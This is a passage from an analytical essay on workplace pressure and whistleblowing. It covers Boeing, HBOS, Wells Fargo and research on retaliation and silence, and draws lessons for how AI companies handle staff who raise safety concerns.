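Seven weeks before the report came out, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Bolts that should have helped hold it in place were missing after repairs at Renton. According to Michigan Public (2025), the NTSB concluded in June 2025 that lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, together with ineffective FAA inspections and audits, had led to the accident. Because the failure was in factory work, the accident is weak evidence about how well the 2020 law protects certification engineers. It is more relevant to Pierson's warning, five and a half years earlier, that workers at the same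 factory were bypassing procedures.

More direct evidence came on 12 September 2025, when the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of the announcement concerned manufacturing, including hundreds of violations of quality rules at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. But the FAA also found that a Boeing employee outside the certification unit had pressured a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

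This happened nearly three years, if not longer, after Congress had banned interference, and the FAA identified the delivery date as the motive. A single case cannot show how common such pressure was. The FAA did not disclose whether the member gave in, how it learned of the incident, or whether the employee was a supervisor and therefore covered by the 2020 law. If the member refused and reported the pressure, the protections may have worked as Congress intended, even though they did not deter the employee.

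The FAA said it had used its maximum authority to impose civil penalties, but the proposed total for all the violations was about a quarter or less of what Moody's had estimated Boeing earned from one MAX before the crashes. A fine of that size gives the company little financial reason to accept a late delivery, though the publicity and closer inspections that come with the fine may cost much more.

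Boeing had 30 days to respond. It said it regretted the door-plug accident and was continuing to strengthen its safety culture, according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) reports that 79% of employees said they were proud to work there, up 12 percentage points from the previous survey. But Airways reported that the earlier survey also found that employees had difficulty raising concerns without fear of retaliation, and a rise in pride does not establish that this has changed. Boeing plans to repeat the survey every year, according to its *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026). It could learn more about safety by asking its certification engineers the 2016 questions again and publishing the answers.

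## HBOS and Wells Fargo

Unlike a delivery deadline, a daily sales target renews every day. HBOS in Britain and Wells Fargo in the United States both got into serious trouble while pursuing growth, and some employees at each bank objected. The best-known objector at HBOS was Paul Moore, whose job was to check that the bank followed its regulator's rules. At Wells Fargo, branch staff were best placed to object, but thousands of them were faking sales themselves.

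### Growth and risk control at HBOS

HBOS was formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland. Its profits grew by at least 10% in all but one of the years to 2006, and analysts admired it. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by two British financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA, concluded that the bank had relied on continuous growth without enough regard for the risks. Each division had its own risk team, which reported to the division's head. A central risk function was supposed to challenge them all.

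In January 2004 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator at the time, told the chief executive, James Crosby, that HBOS was an outlier and that its controls were behind the industry's. It also raised the capital HBOS had to hold from 9% to 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets. At the bank's 2007 size, that half-point increase would have been about £1.4 billion. The accounting firm PwC then reviewed the bank's risk management for the FSA, interviewed 63 people and concluded that the risk management generally worked well. In December the FSA lowered the requirement back to 9%.

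Moore became head of group regulatory risk that same January. In a 2009 memorandum to MPs, which Kamakura's *A case study in risk management failure* reproduces, he wrote that he had told the board to slow down and that the sales culture was badly out of balance with the bank's controls. He said the chief financial officer had prevented the minutes from recording his advice properly. In further evidence, according to Property Week, he said the sales culture had made staff more likely to sell bond funds and credit insurance to people who didn't understand the risks and often didn't need the products.

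### Moore's dismissal and the KPMG review

On 25 October 2004 HBOS told the FSA in confidence that it planned to appoint Jo Dawson, who had been responsible for advisory sales, as group risk director. Moore would report to her. By his account, he learned on 8 November that he was redundant. Two days later Crosby told the FSA that Moore had agreed to leave.

Moore, who sued the bank, says that Crosby dismissed him and wrote that it was "his decision and his alone". According to the journalist Ian Fraser, Moore also argues that HBOS could not have made his post redundant because the regulator required it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since the regulator needed somebody to oversee compliance and HBOS meant to give that responsibility to Dawson. The dates are better evidence for Moore, because the new structure still had a place for him two weeks before he lost his job, so the reorganisation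 alone can't explain his departure.

HBOS's audit committee hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG was the bank's own auditor, and Moore had once been a partner there. Its investigators spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people. In April 2005 they reported that Moore's relationships with important colleagues were a key factor in his dismissal, and that they had seen no evidence that HBOS removed him for doing his job too well. The non-executive directors had been outspoken in criticising him.

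The FCA and PRA later called the choice of KPMG inappropriate even by the standards of the time. But they thought the review looked comprehensive, and Moore told them he had not objected to KPMG at the outset. Crosby complained that KPMG had interviewed "far too many people for far too long", which suggests the review was not a whitewash.

KPMG's explanation is harder to accept as a defence of the bank, because a risk officer who challenges sales managers will often get on badly with them. Bad relationships could mean that the officer is tactless or that he is effective. Moore told the FSA that he got on well with every division except Retail, the one he accused of resisting challenge. The non-executives' opinion should count for more because they did not run the sales operation, although the regulators later found that the board lacked experience and knowledge of banking. This evidence makes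 retaliation plausible but does not prove it.

The FSA delayed approving Dawson until KPMG had presented its early findings, which did not suggest that she was unfit for the post. But she was not a technical risk specialist, and Crosby told the FSA that she could use the job as a "launch pad for a more senior role". People who hope to be promoted by the executives they are supposed to check have a reason not to annoy them.

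### How well Moore's warnings matched the losses

On 1 October 2008 HBOS was close to being unable to pay its debts and asked for emergency help, according to the Bank of England's *Publication of the PRA and FCA review into the failure of HBOS* (2015). Lloyds took over the bank, and the government provided £11.5 billion in support, Littleton Chambers reports. In 2013 Parliament's banking commission blamed a "colossal failure" by senior management and the board. It estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made HBOS insolvent regardless of its funding, according to the UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013).

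In their 2015 report, the regulators also blamed the board and senior executives for failing to challenge a flawed business model. The regulators expected the bank's managers to have had a strategy that could cope with a change in conditions, but not to have predicted a global crisis.

In December 2004, Moore complained to the FSA about HBOS's retail division, which is not on the commission's list of the divisions that ruined the bank. The loans that ruined it were very different from mis-sold insurance. In June 2007, HBOS's thirty largest corporate exposures totalled £32 billion, and the largest was £2.3 billion. The FSA required only £0.8 billion of extra capital against concentrated lending, so losing half of the largest exposure would have used up all of it.

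Moore's broader warning, that the whole bank was growing too fast, fits the losses much better. But he stated it most clearly in his memorandum to MPs, written after the collapse. If he is right about the minutes, the bank's records would not show how broad his warning was in 2004.

Moore (2015), in *HBOS collapse*, responded to the regulators' report under a headline that called him "finally vindicated". He was right about an important weakness, which was that group risk had too little power over the divisions. In September 2005 FSA supervisors told Dawson that a key test was whether group risk could get the divisions to stop doing things, and the following January they still had doubts about its influence. Moore had met this weakness in Retail, and it also left nobody at the centre strong enough to restrain corporate lending. Slowing the whole bank in 2004 would have prevented some of the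 worst loans, but cleaning up retail selling alone would probably not have saved HBOS.

The FSA already knew that growth was outrunning controls, and had said much the same to Crosby in Moore's first month in the job. Its mistake was to let that concern drop. In December 2004 it wrote that it would place "considerable reliance" on group risk, although it had known for weeks that Moore was leaving. PwC had thought it too early to judge Moore's part of the function because he had only just taken over. The FCA and PRA concluded that the FSA had generally trusted banks' managers and control functions too much without testing them.

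### How Wells Fargo's quotas worked

Wells Fargo's branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, which Carrie Tolstedt ran from 2007 to 2016. Its strategy was cross-selling, or persuading existing customers to take more products. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes how the division turned this strategy into a daily quota. Its leaders set sales plans that usually grew every year. Staff called them "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Each region divided its share of the plan among its branches, and daily scorecards showed how far each employee was from the target.

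Some Wells Fargo managers phoned their branches several times a day to ask about sales. Every January the daily targets went up for a campaign called Jump into January. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines, and branch managers had to run between them to a whiteboard and write their sales numbers on it.

The bonuses were small. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who averaged thirteen could earn $800. Over roughly 62 working days, the four extra daily sales add up to about 250 products for another $550, or $2.20 each, and few people would forge a signature for that amount.

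Wells Fargo employees were more worried about losing their jobs than about bonuses. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had left after investigations into faked sales. The employees often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. Blaming pressure was partly an excuse, but an internal investigator had reached the same conclusion in August 2004, writing that the incentive to cheat came from staff's "fear of losing their jobs". Many employees believed they would lose their jobs for missing a target, and that belief mattered even though the directors could not establish how many actually had.

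The bank dismissed about 1% of the division's staff each year for sales violations. If, hypothetically, one employee in ten was cheating, a cheat's risk of dismissal would have been about 10% a year. Cheating could then look safer to anyone who thought missing the quota carried a greater risk.

Bankers used customers' details to open accounts and order cards without asking them. A new account often counted towards the quota only if it had money in it, so some bankers moved money into it from the customer's existing account, a practice known as simulated funding. Others changed customers' phone numbers so that the bank's satisfaction surveys couldn't reach them.

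The fake sales also made the next year's target harder to meet. Suppose a branch meets a target of 1,100 with 1,000 genuine sales and 100 fake ones. If the target rises by 10% a year and genuine demand grows by 3%, the next target is 1,210, but the branch can make only 1,030 genuine sales, so it needs 180 fakes. A year later it needs about 270. If managers had removed the 100 fakes before setting the new target, it would have been 1,100, and the branch would have been only 70 sales short.

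### Dismissing the cheats and keeping the quotas

The 2004 memo reported that cases of cheating had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and dismissals from 21 to 223. Two rival banks had sharply reduced such dismissals by changing their sales incentives. The memo recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing sales goals and stop threatening people who missed them. It went to the chief auditor and several other managers, but the directors found no evidence that it went any higher.

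Tolstedt's division improved its training and monitoring and dismissed employees it caught breaking sales rules, but it also kept raising sales goals until 2013. Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations. It referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation between 2011 and 2016, and nearly all of those who lost their jobs or resigned worked in branches, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the bank.

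John Stumpf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, was pleased to learn in 2013 that only about 1% of staff were losing their jobs for cheating each year, because he took it to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the figure included only the people the bank had caught, and since a new 1% were caught every year, the share of staff who had ever cheated had to be larger.

By 2012 senior regional managers were regularly telling Tolstedt and her deputies that the goals were too high and encouraged misconduct. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, also took the matter to the bank's chief risk officer, and Tolstedt told her to stop speaking to him. Tolstedt's team treated such complaints as attempts to negotiate lower targets. This suspicion was understandable, because any sales manager would like a lower target, but the team could have used its dismissal figures to check whether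 the complaints were true.

In 2005 customers put money into about 90% of new accounts. That share fell below 80% by 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016, after the bank had eased the goals. This fits the managers' complaint, but the bank also tightened its monitoring in those years, so the easier goals may not explain the whole rise.

The board knew much less. In May 2015 its risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals across the division and got a presentation that mentioned 230. Directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals only from the settlements of September 2016, when Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million over 1.5 million bank accounts and 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) reports that one firm advising shareholders wanted all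 twelve continuing directors voted out. The directors were therefore partly defending themselves when they described how little they knew, but Wells Fargo later admitted in its agreement with prosecutors that the division's leaders had played down the problem to the board.

Wells Fargo abolished the product sales goals from 1 October 2016, twelve years after its own investigator had suggested doing so. In the 2020 agreement it accepted a $3 billion penalty and admitted that staff had opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products since 2002.

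### Staff who reported the cheating

A banker who had opened even one fake account could not easily report the practice without risking her job. An honest banker could report it, but she would still face the same quota and look like a poor performer next to colleagues who ranked above her because of fake sales.

Some Wells Fargo employees who reported concerns were later fired. Ashley, a former employee, told NPR (2016) that she had said she could not meet the sales goals ethically, and that towards the end she called human resources or the ethics line about every other day. Wells Fargo fired her. Banks must record such dismissals on a form called a U5, which other banks can see, and no major bank had hired her since. Fox 13's *I called the Wells Fargo ethics line and was fired* (2016) describes a New Jersey man whom the bank fired for lateness eight days after he emailed human resources.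 Wells Fargo replied that it does not tolerate retaliation against people who report concerns in good faith.

The best evidence of retaliation comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US Labor Department agency that investigates many whistleblower complaints. OSHA has ordered Wells Fargo to compensate at least three people.

| Date of order | Who lost their job | What they had reported | Award |
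|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | A manager in the Los Angeles area, in 2010 | Suspected fraud by two bankers he supervised | About $5.4 million and his job back |
| July 2017 | A branch manager in Pomona, California, in 2011 | Bankers she supervised opening accounts without customers' consent | $577,500 and her job back |
| September 2022 | A senior manager in commercial banking, in 2019 | Orders to falsify customer information, and suspected price fixing | More than $22 million |

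In the Los Angeles case, OSHA (2017) found that the manager's reports were at least a contributing factor in his dismissal, which is easier to prove than that they were the main reason. By then he had been out of banking for almost seven years. The bank could appeal all three orders, and it planned to request a full hearing on this one, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4 Million* (2017). The 2022 case (OSHA, *US Department of Labor orders Wells Fargo to pay more than $22M*, 2022) concerned a different part of the bank and a dismissal three years after the branch quotas ended.

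Both California managers had reported people who worked for them, so neither had to confess to anything. A junior banker who had cheated under pressure would have had a much weaker case, because the bank would have had a genuine reason to fire her.

Tim Sloan, who succeeded Stumpf, conceded in January 2017 that some staff might have suffered retaliation for calling the ethics line, according to Fortune (2017). In April the directors wrote that their lawyers had so far found no pattern of retaliation. Both statements could be true, but the lawyers' review was limited and unfinished. Only three of the eleven former employees they approached had agreed to be interviewed. The bank's outside employment lawyers had looked at files on 885 people, most of whom had given their names to the ethics line and faced discipline within a year. They flagged eight as raising concerns, but a personnel file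 that gives lateness as the reason for a dismissal will rarely show whether the manager had another reason.

### What carries over to AI companies

Moore's nearest counterpart in an AI company is a head of safety, or a member of a group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Their job is to raise concerns, so they are less at risk of staying silent than of being overruled or replaced. A company could remove a difficult head of safety, appoint someone from the product side and still truthfully tell outsiders that it has a safety team. It would help if the company needed an outside body's consent to dismiss the head of safety, and if that body also chose who investigated any dispute. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve outside reviewers covers reports about models, not disputes about staff.

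The Wells Fargo parallel is more speculative, because the known complaints from AI companies are about dates and missing safeguards, and safety researchers are much harder to replace than bank tellers. Suppose a test engineer has to complete twenty safety tests a week but can do only fifteen properly, so she reuses old results for the other five. A month later she suspects that one of those five, done properly, would have revealed a dangerous fault. To raise the concern, she has to admit that she faked a test. A company that wants to hear from her needs a quota she can meet honestly and some leniency for people who report their own shortcuts.

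The analogy is weakest on rules. Everyone at Wells Fargo knew that forging a customer's signature was wrong, and the law already protected people who reported fraud, whereas an AI engineer's concern may involve nothing illegal. Moore's position was closer to the engineer's, since lending too fast is not a crime and looked like success until 2008. But he could complain to a regulator with the power to make HBOS hold more capital and to delay the appointment of his successor. AI companies don't have to hold capital in case a model proves dangerous.

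Harm is also easier to count at a bank. Investigators could trace 565,000 suspect credit cards and work out which customers had paid fees, whereas an AI engineer may have to argue about an accident that hasn't happened. But good data helps only if someone with authority wants to understand it. Treasury OIG's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020) found that even Wells Fargo's main regulator had missed chances to act.

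## What experiments, natural experiments and surveys measure

A single case can't show what the same people would have done without the pressure. Thiokol's managers might have approved the Challenger launch with no contract at stake, and some of Wells Fargo's bankers might have cheated for the bonuses alone. Controlled comparisons come closer to an answer. Some are experiments, and others are natural experiments, in which an outside event, such as a change in a benefit, created the difference between people. Few such studies measure whether someone with a safety concern takes it to a person who can act on it, which is what matters at an AI company.

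### The threat of losing a job

Workers who fear for their jobs tend to have worse safety records. In 1999 the psychologist Tahira Probst and her colleagues surveyed workers at two poultry-processing plants that were reorganising, one of which laid off an entire shift. Among 237 workers, those who feared a layoff paid less attention to safety and had more injuries, according to ABC News' *Downsizing Linked to Worker Injury* (2001).

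The causation could run the other way, though, because a worker with a bad safety record has good reason to expect to be laid off first. Probst (2004) acknowledged this problem and described the laboratory experiment she had published in 2002 to get around it. She threatened some participants with layoffs from a simulated job and compared them with others who faced no threat. The threatened group broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work. Because Probst decided who was threatened, a poor safety record can't have caused the threat.

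Participants in a laboratory experiment don't risk their careers, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a real workplace. It also measured whether people cut corners, not whether they stayed silent. The two may be connected, because an engineer who skips a step to protect her job then has something to hide. Similarly, Wells Fargo bankers who had opened fake accounts couldn't report the practice without admitting their own part in it.

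Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) came closer to measuring silence. They used large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly, and counted the safety complaints that employees at individual workplaces filed with the regulator. In the decision rule, a larger benefit lowers L, the loss from retaliation, and leaves the other terms unchanged.

When benefits rose, so did complaints and the violations and penalties that followed, so the extra complaints were probably not mostly frivolous. The effect was concentrated in firms whose weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring suggested that retaliation was more likely.

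This design has a big advantage over collections of whistleblower cases because the researchers didn't have to find anyone who had kept quiet. They could compare the number of complaints before and after the benefit changed. If complaints about the same workplaces rise when benefits improve, some people must have been keeping quiet before.

The main weakness is that governments don't raise benefits at random. They may raise them when unemployment is high or when voters have become more sympathetic to workers, and either could affect complaints directly. It helps that the extra complaints were concentrated in firms likely to retaliate, since a general change of mood should have increased complaints at better employers too. Some of the extra complainants may also have been people who would otherwise have gone to a manager rather than stayed silent.

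American unemployment benefits usually pay a few hundred dollars a week for up to about six months. That matters to a factory worker but would make almost no difference to an engineer with $1.25 million in unvested shares. The nearest equivalent for her would be a guarantee that her shares keep vesting while an independent reviewer examines her dismissal.

### Stock options

The best-known evidence on equity comes from accounting. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied companies that had misreported their finances. These companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting, and those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation.

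Some managers may have granted options to keep employees quiet, as the pattern suggests, but it has other possible explanations. A company that inflates its profits usually inflates its share price too, which makes options an attractive way to pay people regardless of any concern about whistleblowers. Companies that grant many options may also differ in other ways that affect who complains. Because companies did not grant options at random, this is weaker evidence of causation than the study of unemployment benefits.

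The sample also includes only misreporting that somebody eventually discovered. If stock options kept everyone at a company quiet and nobody else found out, that company would be missing from the data, so the true effect could be larger than it appears.

Bad news also reduces the value of options by a larger percentage than the value of shares. Suppose an employee has an option to buy shares at $90 when the price is $100. If the price falls to $85, a share loses 15% of its value, but exercising the option would gain nothing. Staff at AI companies often hold shares or share-like units instead, so a dollar of their equity probably gives them less reason to keep quiet than a dollar of options would, though they tend to hold much more equity.

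### People in a hurry

The classic experiment on hurry took place outside the workplace. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 theology students at Princeton to walk to another building and give a short talk. They told some students that they had time to spare, others that they should go straight over, and a third group that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

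Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who were late. Some of the students were on their way to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

The numbers come from very few people. The late group had ten members, so one more helper would have doubled its rate of helping. Batson and other colleagues ran a similar experiment with 40 students at the University of Kansas in 1978. Again, students in a hurry helped less often, but mainly when they believed that the experimenter was depending on them to arrive. Hurry may therefore reduce helping partly because people feel loyal to whoever is waiting. An engineer who delays a launch similarly lets down colleagues who have worked weekends for it.

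The experiments are good evidence that a little time pressure can change how well-meaning people behave, but neither measured dissent. The students didn't have to contradict a boss, nobody would have punished them for stopping, and they had seconds to decide, while an engineer usually has days. The results can't be used to estimate how many engineers keep quiet about a concern because of a launch date.

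### Competition between companies

The evidence on competition is less direct. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

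The vehicle inspection study shows that competition can weaken a safeguard when the people applying it depend on customers who would prefer leniency. But stations choose where to open, so competition was not randomly assigned. The study also counted passes rather than objections, so we can't tell whether a mechanic at a lenient station protested and lost the argument, kept quiet, or saw nothing wrong. And AI companies' customers don't usually ask for less safety testing, though they may leave if another company releases a better model first.

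The argument that competition keeps AI workers from raising safety concerns rests mostly on accounts from current and former employees and on companies' statements about their rivals. These are good evidence that executives think about competitors, but much weaker evidence of how many engineers drop a concern because of competition. A direct test would vary the threat from a rival, hold the deadline and the risk of dismissal constant, and count how many people object.

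### What happens to people who speak

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

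Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% of those elsewhere. Healthcare fraud often cheats the government, and the US False Claims Act lets people who expose such fraud sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Healthcare differs from other industries in many other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

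Retaliation was somewhat less common in the 30 well-known cases that Beri and Baker collected, at 57–67%. The figure is a range because they found retaliation in 17 cases and couldn't tell in three more. Harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%) were the most common forms, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the whistleblower's career in 43–57% of cases, had little or no effect on it in 23–40%, and helped it in 17–30%.

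One of the people it helped was Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from a settlement and never worked for the company she exposed. More than two-fifths of the organisations were in government, and the most common industry was intelligence. These percentages therefore don't give the odds for an engineer at an AI company.

Beri and Baker saw moral motives in at least 87% of cases, but these were often mixed with other motives. At least a third of the whistleblowers had a grudge, and 27% had some prospect of financial gain. A manager may therefore be right that a critic is bitter even when the critic's warning is accurate.

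*How Costly is Whistleblowing?* studied up to 1,168 people who had brought lawsuits under the False Claims Act. These employees alleged that their companies usually ignored the problem they had raised. By their account, companies opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases and tried to cover the matter up in 10%. Companies fired the employee in more than a third of cases, and there was no retaliation in only 21%.

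Dey and colleagues also checked public records, because people suing a company have a reason to describe its behaviour in the worst light. They compared each whistleblower with a similar person who had held a similar job at the same company. Whistleblowers' incomes were $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower (7.3% to 8.6%), and the gap remained ten years after the lawsuit. Ordinary employees bore most of the loss, while middle and senior managers seemed to avoid it.

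The income figures are rough because the researchers estimated each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood. Someone can take a large pay cut without moving house, so the real losses may well be bigger. The career evidence is less bleak. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average time to a new job was about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as the one they had left. Another 21% became self-employed. However, people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile up to date.

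The average whistleblower in these lawsuits could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years. An AI engineer who reports a dangerous but legal decision cannot bring a comparable lawsuit.

### The people missing from these samples

All three samples leave out the people who stayed silent. This makes the retaliation figures hard to use, because they can mislead in both directions at once. In a hypothetical example, 100 workers have a safety concern. Half work for tolerant employers, who punish 10% of those who speak up, and half work for vindictive employers, who punish 80%. Most workers know which kind of employer they have.

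| | Tolerant employers | Vindictive employers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with a concern | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Workers who speak | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Speakers whom the employer punishes | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Workers who stay silent | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Silent workers whom the employer would have punished | 1 | 32 | 33 |

Of the people who spoke up, 24% suffered retaliation. Those who kept quiet would have faced a 66% risk. A researcher who studied every person who spoke up, but nobody who kept quiet, would conclude that fear of retaliation was exaggerated, even though the silent workers had mostly judged their employers correctly.

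Researchers can't find everyone who raises a concern, and retaliation makes a case more likely to become public. Suppose 50 people raise concerns and 12 of them suffer retaliation, a rate of 24%. If researchers hear about all 12 but only 6 of the other 38, two-thirds of the cases they know about will involve retaliation, about the same as in Beri and Baker's sample.

The same problem affects motives. Even if 87% of whistleblowers acted for moral reasons, this would not show that conscience is what makes people speak, because the same share of their silent colleagues may have been just as troubled but had larger financial commitments. Beri and Baker's notes on silent colleagues might help to settle this, but they were too sparse to publish.

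### Launch dates and personal risk in technology companies

Interviews and surveys can reach technology workers who kept quiet, but they lack the controlled comparison of an experiment. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Of those interviewed, 21 worked on responsible AI, mostly at technology companies. Many people declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study probably missed those under the tightest restrictions.

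Interviewees repeatedly mentioned launch dates. One, whom the researchers call Sam, recalled friendly product teams telling her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Leaders set these dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay its launch. Reviews went better at the design stage, when a team could still change direction easily.

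Some ethics staff also faced a burden of proof similar to the one NASA put on Thiokol's engineers. An intern at a company that profited from user engagement had to look for evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its system alone than by slowing it down. He never saw such evidence while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. When managers change that often, an employee may not know whom to tell about a problem, and whoever promised to fix it may have moved on.

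Another interviewee, Dave, left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics. He had realised that if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become the whistleblower, with no protection. He said nobody really acknowledged the stress this caused him. A count of whistleblowers would not include a departure like his, but the company lost someone well placed to notice later problems.

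A director at a large technology company gave Ali and colleagues a very different account. He said that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, studied what people feel free to say in front of colleagues, or their "license to critique". They had three teams from two companies (12 people) and a group of four activists play a card game about how AI products could go wrong. They then interviewed all but one of the players separately and asked how the game compared with discussions at work.

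Several employees said their normal discussions were much narrower. Time pressure limited them to whatever seemed most relevant, and engineers sometimes dismissed a worry as an "edge case". Other concerns were called "out of scope", which let people end the discussion politely without saying that anyone was wrong. One player found the game more comfortable because what he said was "not going to impact my paycheck next month".

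Fear was only part of the reason people kept quiet. One woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was the one mistaken. She may sometimes have been right to doubt herself, and she needed someone technical to check her reasoning. Protection from dismissal wouldn't help her speak, because she wasn't holding back to save her job.

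One team played the game with its manager, and her subordinates said they could still talk freely. That team did ethics reviews for a living, so criticism was part of the job. Widder and colleagues studied only 16 volunteers, so they can describe how people come to hold back, but not how often it happens.

More recent interviews produced similar findings. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research could readily name the risks in their systems and the safeguards they wanted, but deadlines and rewards for speed hindered them. The lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, said that raising concerns hurt engineers professionally. Her team plans a larger survey to test this.

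### How many software workers object

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Of the 181 who answered the question, 68 (37.57%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The researchers defined an ethical concern broadly, as any practice or feature that might harm users or society. Many respondents described problems with privacy or with access for disabled people, so the figure is weak evidence about catastrophic risks.

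Among survey respondents who had seen ethical issues in their company's software, 23 of 122 (about 19%) said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues, and 31 of 116 (about 27%) said sharing those views had rarely or never influenced the product. These answers allow a rough comparison between staying silent and being ignored. The survey did not ask about retaliation.

This is less silence than the interviews might suggest, perhaps because pointing out that an app doesn't work with a screen reader is much easier than asking a company to cancel a launch. People who shared their views more often also reported more influence, with a correlation of 0.585, where 1 is a perfect match. They may have spoken up because they expected managers to listen, as the decision rule predicts, or repeating a point may make it more likely to succeed.

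Deadlines seemed to interfere with ethical considerations more often than other priorities did. Only 22 of 180 people said that meeting a release date mattered most when their company developed new features, but 14 of those 22 said that this interfered with ethical considerations. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. The share was similar among people who said that satisfying investors mattered most, at 14 of 25.

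The sample was also unusual in that White men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones each made up about 28% of it. Olson and colleagues attribute this to the mix of people who work in software and who use Prolific. Women and Black respondents were more likely to feel that colleagues valued their opinions on ethics, so a different sample mix would have produced different totals. Few respondents are likely to work at a company that trains the most advanced AI models.

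### Students choosing an employer

Some people decide how much weight to give ethical concerns before they have a job. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked pay highest, at an average of 2.31 out of 7. Ethical concerns ranked lowest of the six factors on the researchers' list, at an average of 5.01.

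The survey software showed examples to students who had applied to a company linked to a concern they had expressed, and asked them to explain. Only 55% of these students said they were now less likely to apply there. Many mentioned the job market, and one wrote of taking an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Others argued that if they refused, the company would hire someone else. An AI company makes almost the same argument when it says that a rival would release the model anyway. In the decision rule, both arguments reduce what a refusal seems to achieve.

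The students also underestimated one another's concern. About 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates people's privacy, but only 1% thought this was the typical view in their field. For damage to users' mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%. If they carry this mistake into their first jobs, everyone on a team could share a worry while assuming nobody else has it. An anonymous poll before a launch would be an easy way to check for this.

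A student who takes a job at a company she distrusts may still raise concerns once she works there, so students' choice of employer doesn't show whether they would speak up. The sample is also too small to represent computer science students in general, as Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge.

### What AI company insiders have said

Karl Koch of AIWI told The Cognitive Revolution that probably only a few thousand people in the world work closely enough on the most advanced models to spot the most serious problems. He also gave early results from a survey of such insiders, in which 55% did not know that their company had a whistleblowing policy, although the company claimed to have one. More than 90% couldn't name any organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

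AIWI distributed that survey partly through its own network, so the respondents may have been more worried than their colleagues. Results of 100% also tend to come from small or like-minded groups. Still, people interested in whistleblowing should know more than most about their company's policy, which makes the 55% more striking.

*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* quotes an insider who expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal. Most of the evidence on retaliation would miss such consequences, because researchers can count firings much more easily than exclusions from meetings.

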